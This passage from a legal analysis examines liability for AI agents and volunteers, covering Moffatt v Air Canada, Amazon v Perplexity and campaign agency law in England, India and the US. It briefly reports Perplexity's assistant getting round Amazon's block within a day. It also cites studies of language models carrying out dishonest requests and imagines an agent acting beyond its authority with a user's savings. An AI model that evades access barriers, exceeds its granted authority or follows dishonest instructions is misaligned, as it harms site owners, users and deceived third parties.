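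The views lead to different answers when software goes beyond its instructions. A human agent who exceeds instructions can be personally liable, as with the assistant's extra $50. A human agent who hides the principal's identity also becomes a party to the contract, which gives agents a reason to say whom they act for. Software can neither pay the $50 nor perform the contract, so the user, the company behind the software or the outsider must bear the loss. Authority rules written for humans don't settle which of them does.

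A company that supplies software can be an agent in the full legal sense. FKKS describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, acted as the agent of the employers using them.

### Companies that disowned their software

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduction, but the airline did not grant it.

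Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

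The tribunal found Air Canada directly liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to keep its own website accurate. The tribunal therefore didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can have authority. The case is still often cited as proof that chatbots can bind companies, and the decision isn't binding on other courts.

A regional court in Munich went further in a judgment of 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the system had confused them with other companies. Moffatt was a customer of the airline, whereas the publishers were complaining about answers Google had given to other people.

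Google has long had some protection in Germany for search results that only point to other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains why a Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. The summaries were in Google's own words, they included claims that appeared in none of the sources, and protecting them would have left the victims with no remedy. The court also rejected the defences that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. That seems right, since a warning to readers doesn't protect the publisher they are reading about.

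The order is temporary and carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google said it would appeal. It maintains that its summaries are designed to reflect what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Like the Canadian tribunal, the court held the company responsible for its own content. Both cases concerned statements on a company's own pages, so they give little guidance on software that a volunteer runs under a party's name.

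### When a website refuses the AI agent

A user can authorise an AI agent to act for her, but she can't always make a website's owner let it in. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are disputing this in the US courts. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and, on 19 August 2025, put up a technical barrier. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version that got around the barrier within 24 hours.

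Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that the assistant had the users' permission but not Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party.

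The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, and those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably hadn't broken either statute.

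The court held that Perplexity needed nobody's permission under these statutes because it wasn't the one entering. It did not hold that a user's permission is enough. A court might well rule differently on an AI agent that visits a site from its maker's own servers. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including in tort, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

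That could leave users open to lawsuits. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers get event tickets. He suggests that a court may treat a software company as the one acting if it helps its users enough, but nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

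On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law.

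Treating software as a tool makes its user responsible, whether that is an airline dealing with its customers or a shopper dealing with Amazon.

### A vague instruction: "get turnout up"

Suppose a campaign manager gives an AI agent a voter list, a texting account and the instruction "get turnout up". The manager has plainly authorised reminders, directions to polling places and offers of a lift, but not a fake deadline, because no reasonable helper would think the campaign wanted to deceive its own voters.

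The harder cases are legal tactics that the campaign manager might hate. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer sent Michigan households letters showing whether they and their neighbours had voted in past elections, and promising an updated list after the next one. Turnout was 37.8%, against 29.7% among households that got no letter. An AI agent looking for the most effective method could easily choose this one. The manager may be furious when angry voters start to call, but the campaign would probably answer for the letters, because a principal who grants an agent wide discretion has to accept the reasonable choices the agent makes.

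AI researchers face the same difficulty. Nobody can list every step a system should or shouldn't take in the real world, so developers train models to fill the gaps acceptably, which they call value alignment. Desai and Riedl liken express instructions to the objective a programmer specifies, and implied authority to what the system should infer about everything left out. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, first with examples of good answers and then by scoring the model's own answers.

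Comparing implied authority with alignment is useful, but the two standards can differ. Implied authority depends on what a particular principal would want in the situation, while alignment training instils general values that the developer chose for everyone. An AI agent that gives its user's savings to a children's hospital may be acting on admirable values, but it has no authority to make the gift. Ordinary errands can raise the same problem, as with a shopping bot mentioned by Riedl and Desai that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. During a bird flu outbreak, some users would accept a very high price and others would go without eggs.

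Desai and Riedl mainly object that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness leave out loyalty, which human agents owe their principals. They cite OpenAI's published specification of February 2025, under which a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then the application developer's and then the user's. They argue that such software would legally be the agent of the company that deploys it. The campaign manager's vague instruction may therefore conflict with a hidden one, such as one to send as many paid texts as possible.

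### Experiments on delegation

Vague instructions can also be convenient for the person who gives them. In three laboratory experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010, *Self-Interest through Delegation*) had people repeatedly either decide how much of $10 to share with a stranger or hire someone to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when hired agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals didn't have to order an agent to be selfish, because they could hire one who shared little.

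*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whom people punish for an unfair decision when the decision could be delegated. In groups of four, one member could give everyone five points, or give nine each to themselves and a second member and one each to the other two. The first member could also let the second member decide. Afterwards, one of the two potential losers could give up a point to take points away from others. When the second member made the unfair choice, the losers mostly punished the second member. They punished the first member much less than they punished people who had made the unfair choice themselves.

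*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human delegate with a machine. Its 13 studies involved more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they could only set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. In studies with written instructions, language models carried out fully dishonest requests far more often than human agents did.

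Only Bartling and Fischbacher measured blame; Hamman and colleagues measured generosity, and Köbis and colleagues measured cheating. Bartling and Fischbacher's participants blamed a human who could have chosen fairly and could lose points for not doing so. Software can't lose anything, so the blame might return to whoever gave the instruction. The studies also used games for small sums, played by people with no reputation to protect.

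Still, the experiments are a good reason for courts to take implied authority seriously. If only explicit orders counted, a principal could benefit from cheating by setting a goal and asking no questions. Someone who moves a slider all the way to profit, in a task where the only way to earn more is to lie, has made her wishes fairly clear. An instruction to "get turnout up" is less clear, because an honest campaign would give the same one.

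### The polling-date case

A voter in the invented case could try to hold the party responsible under each kind of authority. This leaves aside election statutes, which have their own definitions of a campaign's agent.

The volunteer plausibly had actual authority to send the texts, since telling voters when to vote is a normal part of contacting the people on the party's list. Getting the date wrong doesn't take the conversation outside that authority. Whether the volunteer was authorised to use the software is less certain. If the party had told volunteers not to load the list into outside tools, the mailing was unauthorised. If it had said nothing, a volunteer in 2026 could reasonably have thought that a texting assistant was acceptable. But authority alone doesn't make the party liable. As with vicarious liability, if the volunteer was careful, the party has no wrong to answer for unless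 it would have committed one by sending the same texts itself.

To prove apparent authority, a voter would need evidence of something the party itself did, such as posting a web page announcing that volunteers would text supporters, or sending earlier official messages from the same number. The party's name on the texts isn't enough, because the volunteer typed it in. The party did supply the voter list, but that doesn't help either, because voters didn't know it had.

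Ratification depends on what the party did once it knew. If it boasted of reaching 40,000 voters before anyone had noticed the error, it didn't accept the wrong date. If it learned of the error and kept using the replies to recruit supporters, a voter could argue that it had accepted the mailing, including the mistake. The party might answer that each text was a separate act and that it adopted only the harmless ones, but that is hard to maintain if every text had the same wrong date. The party would be much safer if it sent a correction the same day and didn't use the replies.

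## Candidates and parties answering for campaign workers

Under the ordinary rules of authority alone, a candidate could let her supporters bribe voters and still keep her seat because she had never authorised the bribes. To prevent this, English judges in the nineteenth century gave "agent" a much wider meaning in election cases than it has in contract law. India later made more depend on the candidate's consent, while US regulators stayed close to ordinary agency law.

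Any rule based on control is hard to apply to volunteers. Nobody pays them, many decide for themselves whom to approach and what to say, and a candidate who knows little about their methods can easily disown them. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, says in *Definitions of "Agent" for BCRA Regulations on Non-Federal Funds or Soft Money* (2006) that campaigns welcome nearly any volunteer, whatever their skills or motives. It adds that few businesses have large numbers of people working for them unpaid and without their knowledge.

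### England: losing a seat through other people's misconduct

Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, an election is void if an election court reports the winner "personally guilty or guilty by his agents of any corrupt or illegal practice". Corrupt practices, the more serious group, include bribery, voting in someone else's name and undue influence on voters. Illegal practices include paying canvassers and making false statements about a rival. In the High Court's *Erlam v Rahman* (2015), Commissioner Richard Mawrey explained that the challenger doesn't have to show that the misconduct changed the result, so an MP with a majority of 20,000 who arranged a single bogus vote would lose the seat.

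The wide meaning of "agent" dates from a time when candidates, who were usually upper-class, left most of their campaigning to supporters they gathered. In the Wakefield case of 1874, the judge reasoned that ordinary agency law would make it "almost impossible to prevent corruption". He held candidates responsible for people who canvassed for them if the candidate or an authorised agent had reasonable knowledge of the canvassing. This applied even if the candidate didn't know about any bribery or had forbidden it.

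In the Great Yarmouth case of 1906, a judge said that someone becomes a candidate's agent if the candidate employs him to get votes, authorises him to get them, or knows that he is getting them and accepts the result. In each case, he told candidates, "you cannot retain the benefit which those illegal acts have helped to procure". He admitted that this was hard on them. Accepting a supporter's help resembles ratification but is much easier to prove, because the candidate need only have accepted the help in general, without knowing about the illegal act. The two judges in the case still disagreed about whether the man in question had been an agent.

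Today the members of a campaign team are normally the candidate's agents, even those she has never met. A member of the public who bribes his neighbours on his own initiative is probably not her agent. His bribes can void the election only under section 164 of the Act, which deals with general corruption. That section applies when misconduct by anyone was so widespread that it may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result.

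The Act also gives candidates a narrow defence when their agents are guilty of undue influence, of an illegal practice or of "treating", which means buying voters food or drink. The candidate must prove that:

- neither she nor her official election agent committed any offence, and the agents acted against their orders and without their connivance;
- she and her election agent took all reasonable steps to prevent offences;
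- the offences were trivial, unimportant and limited;
- the election was otherwise free of corrupt and illegal practices on her side.

A candidate has no such defence for bribery or forged votes, so one forged vote by a volunteer unseats her and also removes her defence to everything else.

Lutfur Rahman won the 2014 election for mayor of Tower Hamlets, in London, by 37,395 votes to 34,143. Mawrey declared the election void the following April. He found that Rahman's agents had committed corrupt and illegal practices, including voting in other people's names, according to a later list of the findings by Lord Justice Lloyd Jones. Mawrey also found Rahman personally guilty of bribery, undue influence and making false statements about a rival. Because of those personal findings, Rahman was banned from standing for office for five years for the corrupt practices and three for the illegal one,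 according to the High Court (2017). Guilt through agents also leads to such bans, according to Mawrey's summary of the law, but Rahman's were based on what he had done himself.

It is hard to tell how much the wide test has helped keep elections honest. Election courts heard 93 petitions between 1870 and 1911, according to *Electoral Law Legal Challenge* (2025), and contemporaries thought the reforms of the period were thoroughly successful. But Parliament also introduced the secret ballot in 1872, and in 1883 it regulated campaign spending by channelling it through the election agent. Either change could have reduced bribery even without the wide test.

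The wide test doesn't apply throughout the United Kingdom. Under section 114 of the *Electoral Law Act (Northern Ireland) 1962*, a candidate is liable for certain corrupt practices by an agent only if she authorised or consented to them.

### India: consent to the particular act

Consent matters much more in India. *Section 123 in The Representation of the People Act, 1951* (Indian Kanoon, 1951) defines undue influence as interference with the free exercise of an electoral right. The interference may come from the candidate, an agent, or "any other person with the consent of the candidate or his election ...". A supporter counts as an agent only if he acted as one with the candidate's consent.

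Under section 100 of the same Act, an election is void if the winner or his election agent committed the corrupt practice or consented to it. If some other agent acted without their consent, the challenger must also prove that the misconduct materially affected the result.

Chief Justice Hidayatullah's 1969 judgment in *Samant N. Balakrishna v. George Fernandez* shows how much this protects a candidate. In 1967 Fernandez beat S. K. Patil in Bombay South by 147,841 votes to 118,407. During the campaign, the newspaper *Maratha* published false attacks on Patil's character. Its editor, Atrey, campaigned for Fernandez and ran a regular column promoting him. Fernandez's lawyer conceded that Atrey could be treated as an agent and that some of the articles were false. In England, Fernandez might well have lost his seat because of those concessions.

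The Supreme Court of India let Fernandez keep his seat. Consent had to be specific to each corrupt practice, and Atrey had published the attacks as an editor with his own grudge against Patil. The challengers identified no false statement in the column that promoted Fernandez. Knowledge of the articles would not have been enough, because the current election law requires consent, while an older one had referred to "knowledge and connivance". Hidayatullah contrasted this with the case of a candidate who had left his campaign entirely to an agent, seen the agent's posters defaming a rival and paid for them. The court in that case had inferred consent from those facts.

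The judges still had to decide whether the articles had affected the result. Other candidates had received 38,565 votes, more than Fernandez's margin over Patil, and the judges refused to guess how many votes the articles had changed. Because ballots are secret, few challengers will be able to prove such an effect. The Indian test is fairer than the English one to candidates who can't control their supporters, but it also rewards candidates who avoid being asked for permission.

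### The United States: actual authority only

The Federal Election Commission's definition of an agent covers campaign money, not what campaigners tell voters. In 2002 Congress restricted "soft money", which politicians had been raising outside the federal limits, and tightened the rules on outside groups that coordinate their spending with a candidate. These restrictions also bind a candidate's agents. The Commission defined an agent as "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied" to take certain actions, such as soliciting funds or helping to produce certain political communications.

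The Commission's earlier rule had also covered people whose position in a campaign made it reasonably appear that they could authorise spending, a form of apparent authority. The Commission dropped this part because it feared that candidates would become liable for "a rogue or misguided volunteer".

Opponents of the new definition sued. In *Shays v. FEC* (2004), a federal court accepted the definition as a permissible reading of the statute but found the Commission's explanation inadequate, because the Commission had not said why it was abandoning the old rule or considered whether the new one would make evasion easier. The Commission's fear about volunteers was also mistaken, because a volunteer alone can't create apparent authority.

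The Commission reconsidered the definition in 2006 and kept it, with better reasons. It argued that actual authority covers more than the critics assumed. If a candidate appoints a fundraising chair and privately tells him to avoid soft money, the chair still has authority to raise funds, and the candidate may be liable if the chair raises soft money. A candidate who forbids something "with a wink and a nod" has also authorised it.

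The Commission also thought that apparent authority had the wrong purpose. Courts developed it to protect people who lose money by relying on appearances, whereas the soft-money rules exist to prevent corruption. To show the danger of an apparent-authority rule, the Commission imagined a candidate who tells a donor that his old friend Tom, an environmentalist, is one of the reasons he keeps getting elected. Tom later asks the donor to give soft money to an environmental group. Officials could then investigate whether the donor reasonably took Tom for the candidate's agent. Under the actual-authority rule, the inquiry would end at once because the candidate never asked Tom to do anything.

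Tom's case is a good argument for the narrow rule, since an investigation could scare people like him out of politics. The Commission's other main argument, that in three years nobody had found the definition being used to evade the law, is weaker because investigators who have to stop early are less likely to find evasion.

### A campaign's debts and a rally crowd

When someone sues a US candidate for money, courts apply ordinary contract and tort law. Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, ran for the Senate in Pennsylvania in 1991 and lost. His campaign committee had hired Karl Rove's company to raise money by mail. The company sent 695,094 letters and brought in more than $750,000, but the committee ran out of money and left $169,732 unpaid.

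Judge Wiener (1994), in *Karl Rove & Company v. Thornburgh*, held Thornburgh personally liable for the debt along with the committee. There was no evidence that he had seen the contract, but the committee was unincorporated, and under Texas and Pennsylvania law a member of such a body is liable for a contract that he authorised, assented to or ratified. Merely knowing about the contract wouldn't have been enough. But Thornburgh had lent his signature and donor list and edited some of the letters, and he admitted that he could have stopped the mailings at any time.

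The Republican National Committee warned that such liability would discourage people from running for office. Wiener replied that candidates can protect themselves by incorporating the campaign committee, or by writing into every contract that the supplier may collect only from that committee. Neither precaution helps against a stranger whom a campaign worker has injured. The stranger has signed no contract, and incorporation doesn't excuse candidates from their own wrongs.

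Candidates are harder to hold liable for what a crowd does. At a rally in Louisville in March 2016, Donald Trump reacted to protesters by saying "Get 'em out of here", and members of the audience pushed and punched them. The protesters sued, arguing among other things that the attackers had acted as agents of Trump and his campaign. In *Nwanguma v. Trump* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky accepted that a volunteer can be an agent, but it dismissed the claim based on agency because the protesters hadn't alleged that the campaign had a right to control how the attackers behaved. An allegation that the attackers did what Trump told them to do wasn't enough. The judge compared the case to an earlier one in Kentucky, in which an employee's spouse caused a car accident while running an errand for a shop. The shop had supplied the money for the errand but had no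 say in how the spouse did it, so the spouse was not its agent.

The judge let a claim for incitement go ahead, but an appeals court rejected it the following year in the ruling summarised in Justia's *Nwanguma v. Trump* (2018). The campaign therefore had no liability as a principal for attacks that followed an instruction shouted to a crowd. Typing an instruction into an AI agent differs in a relevant way because the campaign can usually set the software's permissions beforehand and switch it off afterwards, control that Trump's campaign did not have over the people who came to hear him.

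### The cloned voice in New Hampshire

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", as though voting in the primary would use it up. According to the federal district court in New Hampshire in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), political consultant Steve Kramer commissioned the message and used AI to generate it, Voice Broadcasting Corporation and Life Corporation placed the calls for him, and Lingo Telecom, a phone company, helped deliver them.

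| Proceeding | Against whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission, 2024 | Kramer | A $6 million penalty for nearly 10,000 illegal calls with false caller identification |
| Criminal trial in New Hampshire, June 2025 | Kramer | Acquittal |
| Civil claim by the League of Women Voters and three voters | The three companies | Settlements in 2025 |
| The same civil claim | Kramer | $7,500 for each of the three voters, and an order against similar calls |

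A jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Five months later he lost the civil case. The two results are compatible because the prosecutors had to prove crimes beyond reasonable doubt, while the voters sued under other statutes and only had to show that their case was more likely true than not. Kramer also never answered the civil claim, so the court took the voters' factual allegations as true. He then said he would not pay the $22,500, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

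The three voters all recognised the call as a fake and still voted. They won anyway because the statutes set fixed sums for each violation: $500 under the federal law on automated calls and $1,000 under each of two New Hampshire election laws. The court tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly. Fixed sums mean that voters don't have to put a dollar value on a lost vote, which is a serious obstacle when they sue in negligence.

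Kramer didn't place the calls himself, but the court held him liable under the law on automated calls for the actions of his agents, the two companies that placed them. His case only modestly supports holding other people liable for what their agents do, since he didn't contest it and the companies were doing what he had hired them to do. The voters didn't sue any campaign, so the court didn't consider whether a candidate would have been liable for the calls.

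### Matching the test to the sanction

| System | Who counts as an agent | What else the challenger must prove | What the candidate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Anyone whose canvassing the campaign knows about | Nothing, once an agent's corrupt or illegal practice is proved | The seat, plus a ban if she is personally guilty |
| India | Anyone acting as an agent with the candidate's consent | Consent to the particular practice, or a material effect on the result | The seat |
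| US campaign finance rules | Anyone with actual authority for the activity | That the agent was acting on the candidate's behalf | An investigation and a fine |

The English test can make a candidate answer for a volunteer she has never met, who did something she had expressly forbidden. That would be deeply unfair if the penalty were prison, but it is much easier to defend when she only has to fight the election again. The court then has to decide whether the result should stand, and a bribed vote is still dishonest when the candidate is innocent. Mawrey compared elections to sport, in which a cheat is disqualified even if he would have won anyway.

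A rerun still hurts people who did nothing wrong. More than 36,000 people had made Rahman their first choice, most of them presumably honestly. A wide test also gives losing candidates a reason to search the winner's campaign for one dishonest helper. English law limits this risk by requiring the challenger to prove the corrupt or illegal practice beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, though the candidate's connection with the culprit can be slight.

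In English law, losing a seat over an election offence doesn't make a candidate a criminal or send them to prison, because election courts and criminal courts have separate powers over the same offences, as 11KBW's *Local Government Election Court* explains. Ruinous financial penalties call for similar caution. The $6 million penalty was aimed at the man who had planned the calls. If candidates could face that sum for calls made by a volunteer they didn't know, they would be unwise to accept volunteers at all. Thornburgh owed far less, and the court still wanted evidence that he had personally gone along with the contract.

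### The polling-date case

Suppose the party's candidate wins the election in which the volunteer's texting assistant sent 40,000 voters the wrong polling date. An English court would probably treat the volunteer as the candidate's agent, because the party had supplied the voter list and knew volunteers were using it to contact people. A rule against outside software would not change that. But to unseat the candidate on this basis, the court would also have to find that somebody had committed a corrupt or illegal practice. Deceiving voters can amount to undue influence, but an honest mistake is not deception. If neither the volunteer nor anyone else knew the date was wrong, the candidate would almost certainly keep the seat.

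The outcome would differ across the three systems if the volunteer instead noticed the error early but let the mailing continue because most of the remaining names belonged to the other side's supporters.

In England the candidate answers for the volunteer's deception, and the election is void unless the narrow defence applies. The candidate could argue that she had banned such tools and trained her volunteers well. But she would also have to persuade the court that tens of thousands of false texts were trivial, and she would almost certainly fail.

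In India the challenger would first look for consent. Giving the volunteer a voter list isn't consent to deceiving the people on it, and under the *Fernandez* decision, merely knowing about the texts wouldn't be consent either. Without proof of consent, the challenger would have to prove that the texts materially affected the result. He might find hundreds of voters who had gone to the polls on the wrong day, but he couldn't prove how they would have voted. The candidate would probably stay in office unless there was evidence of approval, such as a message from the election agent telling the volunteer to carry on.

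The US definition of "agent" wouldn't apply to a volunteer who gave voters the wrong polling date, because that breaks no rule about soft money or coordinated spending. If a court borrowed the definition for another purpose, the volunteer might well meet it, since telling people when to vote was part of the job. Voters would more likely sue under the kind of statutes used against Kramer. They would have a strong case against the volunteer, but to hold the party liable they would need to show that it had a right to control how the volunteer worked, which the protesters in Louisville had failed to allege. If the voters won, they would get money or a court order, but the candidate would keep the seat.

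### Volunteers can go to prison

Each of these systems relies on the threat of punishing the worker, which doesn't work on software. In England, a volunteer who votes in someone else's name faces up to two years in prison, whatever happens to the candidate. Kramer stood trial, though the jury acquitted him. Most campaign workers presumably don't want to risk prison or a trial, so the law can allow some distance between them and the candidate.

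Prosecution can't deter an AI agent, and an AI agent can't be guilty of an offence. This leaves a gap in the English rule, under which a candidate can be "guilty by his agents" only if an agent is guilty. If a sub-agent changed the date and no human knew, the court would have no offence to report. The rule on general corruption doesn't fill the gap, because it also requires corrupt or illegal practices. A campaign that replaced 500 canvassers with software would have fewer people who could go to prison and fewer whose crimes could lose it the seat.

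Parliament could close the gap by voiding an election only if false messages from a campaign's AI agent were so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. Section 164 already uses that standard for misconduct by strangers, and a campaign has far more influence over its own software than over strangers. This might be better than treating whatever the agent does as if a human canvasser had done it deliberately, which would go too far because one faulty text could then void an election that a candidate had won by 20,000 votes.

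The American reason for a narrow test is also weaker for software. The Federal Election Commission wanted to protect citizens who take part in politics, and software isn't a citizen. Some of that protection should still extend to a volunteer who uses an AI agent to write to neighbours, because the volunteer is taking part in politics and may know no more about the tool than the candidate does. The case for protection is much weaker when the campaign itself buys and deploys the software.

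Software could make the Indian test easier to satisfy, because a texting service may keep every message, approval and invoice, while a canvasser's doorstep conversation leaves no record. The candidate was found to have consented to the defamatory posters because the candidate had seen and paid for them. An election agent who opened a report containing the false texts and then paid for more of them would be in much the same position.

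Any wider rule for AI agents would have to deal with impersonation. A rival could cheaply run a thousand AI agents under a candidate's name and have them lie to voters. Under the English cases, the agents' lies shouldn't count against her while she doesn't know about the agents, or if she refuses their help once she does. As soon as she finds out, she would be wise to disown them publicly and ask the companies hosting them to shut them down.

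## Sellers, unions and movements answering for people they do not employ

Candidates usually have some idea who their volunteers are, but a company may never meet the independent dealers who sell for it. A trade union's local representatives are elected by their workmates, and a protest movement may not even have a membership list. When such people break the law, judges consider what the organisation could control, what it knew and what it gained, not just how the relationship is officially described. In the United States, the constitutional right to protest also limits a movement's liability.

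### The 2013 ruling on sales calls

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls, and people who don't want sales calls can put their numbers on a national do-not-call registry. Dish Network, a satellite television company, sold its service partly through outside firms, some of which called registered numbers. Two courts hearing claims against Dish asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which helps enforce the Act, when a seller must answer for calls that someone else makes.

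In May 2013 the FCC ruled that a seller does not "initiate" a call that an outside telemarketer places, so the seller isn't directly liable for it. But the seller can be vicariously liable under ordinary agency law, including the rules on apparent authority and ratification. According to the FCC's *Brief for Federal Communications Commission* (2013), sellers are in the best position to police their telemarketers, and without liability they could profit from illegal calls. A seller can protect itself by choosing reputable telemarketers, monitoring them and making them promise to cover its losses.

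The FCC also listed facts that could help to make a seller liable:

- the telemarketer can use systems and information that only the seller would normally control, or can enter customers' details into them;
- the telemarketer may use the seller's name or trademark;
- the seller wrote, approved or reviewed the sales scripts;
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the telemarketer was breaking the law and took no effective steps to stop it.

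Dish objected that apparent authority must come from something the principal showed to outsiders. It had a point, since a person who answers the phone can't see who has a login to Dish's computers. Most of these facts are better evidence of control than of apparent authority, and judges in the later Dish cases used several of them that way.

The list is not binding. Dish asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review it, but the court dismissed the request in *DISH Network, L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014) because the guidance had only the power to persuade. Tifft explains in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025) that since a Supreme Court decision that year, trial courts have had to give the FCC's views on the Act only "appropriate respect". This probably makes little difference to sellers, because appeals courts have reached the same position on vicarious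 liability by applying ordinary agency law.

### Dish and the dealers it disowned

Thomas Krakauer put his number on the national do-not-call registry in 2003. In May 2009 he began getting calls from Satellite Systems Network (SSN), which then marketed only Dish. He complained to Dish, which added him to its own do-not-call list, and he later sued on behalf of other people whom SSN had called illegally. Dish relied on a clause in its contract with SSN saying that SSN was not its agent, but the jury found that it was. Judge Wilkinson (2019) upheld the verdict in *Krakauer v. Dish Network, L.L.C.*

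The contract gave Dish broad authority over SSN's business, including its technology and record-keeping. SSN could use Dish's name and logo. Dish had also told 46 state attorneys general that it had authority over SSN's compliance with telemarketing law. Wilkinson reasoned that agency law protects outsiders, who would lose that protection if two companies could opt out of it by contract. Companies that use independent contractors must let them operate independently.

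Dish pointed out that it had occasionally told SSN to obey the law. The trial judge called these instructions "empty words", because Dish did nothing to monitor SSN and repeatedly ignored violations it learned of. She also did not believe that Dish was unaware of the scale of the problem. SSN had made tens of thousands of illegal calls in little more than a year, and even a cursory check would have uncovered them. The jury awarded $400 a call. The judge tripled this because the violations were wilful, bringing the total to more than $61 million for 18,066 people.

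The federal government and four states brought an even larger case. Dish had about 50 "order-entry retailers", including SSN, that sold its service by phone across the country. They typed orders straight into Dish's computer system, and Dish installed the equipment, collected the customers' payments and paid the retailers a commission. Their contracts also disclaimed agency, but they had to follow "Business Rules" that Dish could change at any time, for any reason or none. Judge Easterbrook concluded in *United States v. Dish Network L.L.C.* (2020) that this gave Dish complete control. He held that a principal is liable if it learns of its agents' illegal acts, does nothing and keeps the gains, even if it once told them in general terms to follow the law.

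Easterbrook doubted that hiring a seller was enough by itself. He reasoned that engaging a contractor causes calls, but not necessarily illegal ones, and that it would make no sense to say Dish caused its retailers' speeding offences. He contrasted Dish with a small business that had asked a marketing firm to fax adverts to about 100 addresses around Terre Haute, Indiana. The firm also sent more than 4,500 faxes further afield. The business was liable only for the faxes it had ordered, because it neither knew about the rest nor gained from them.

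The trial judge had ordered Dish to pay $280 million for more than 65 million violations, or about $4 each. Easterbrook sent the award back to be recalculated because the trial judge had based it on Dish's ability to pay instead of the harm. Dish then settled for $210 million, with $126 million going to the federal government and $84 million to the states, according to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*.

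### Why Royal escaped

Royal Administration Services sold service contracts for cars, a kind of extended warranty, through about 20 marketing firms. One of them, All American Auto Protection, called two people in Nevada whose numbers were on the national Do Not Call registry. In *Jones v. Royal Administration Services, Inc*, Judge Smith (2018) held that Royal wasn't liable for the calls, after weighing ten factors much like those US courts use to tell employees from contractors.

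| Fact | Dish | Royal |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the work | Could rewrite its retailers' rules at will | Approved scripts, but only for the part of a call that pitched a Royal plan |
| Power to discipline | Learned of violations and looked the other way | Once suspended the firm on suspicion that it was breaking Royal's rules |
| Shared systems | Retailers entered orders directly into Dish's system | Gave access to an online quoting tool; the firm used its own phones and computers |
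| Other clients | SSN marketed only Dish when it called Krakauer | The firm sold for many companies |
| Knowledge | Knew of the illegal calls | Heard assurances from the firm's managers that they were complying |
| Profit | Gained customers from the illegal calls | The only plan pitched to the claimants was one Royal didn't sell through this firm |

Royal's contract banned robocalls by name, and Smith took this as proof that All American had no actual authority to make them. Easterbrook gave Dish no credit for a more general instruction. The two decisions are compatible if a ban no longer protects a company that knows its sellers ignore it and keeps the customers they bring in. The claimants didn't argue apparent authority or ratification on appeal, so Smith left open whether either could make a company like Royal liable. The claimants had little hope of collecting from All American, which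 dismissed its lawyers because it expected to go bankrupt.

### Affiliates who choose their own AI agents

Suppose a solar panel company pays 300 affiliates a commission for each new customer, and each affiliate picks its own AI agent to phone homeowners. One agent keeps calling people on the do-not-call registry.

Here the legal status of software matters less than it does for an employer, because the affiliate is a person or company that can break the law. Wilkinson described liability under the do-not-call rules as strict, so a homeowner doesn't have to prove that the affiliate was careless in trusting its software. The main dispute would be whether the affiliate was the solar company's agent.

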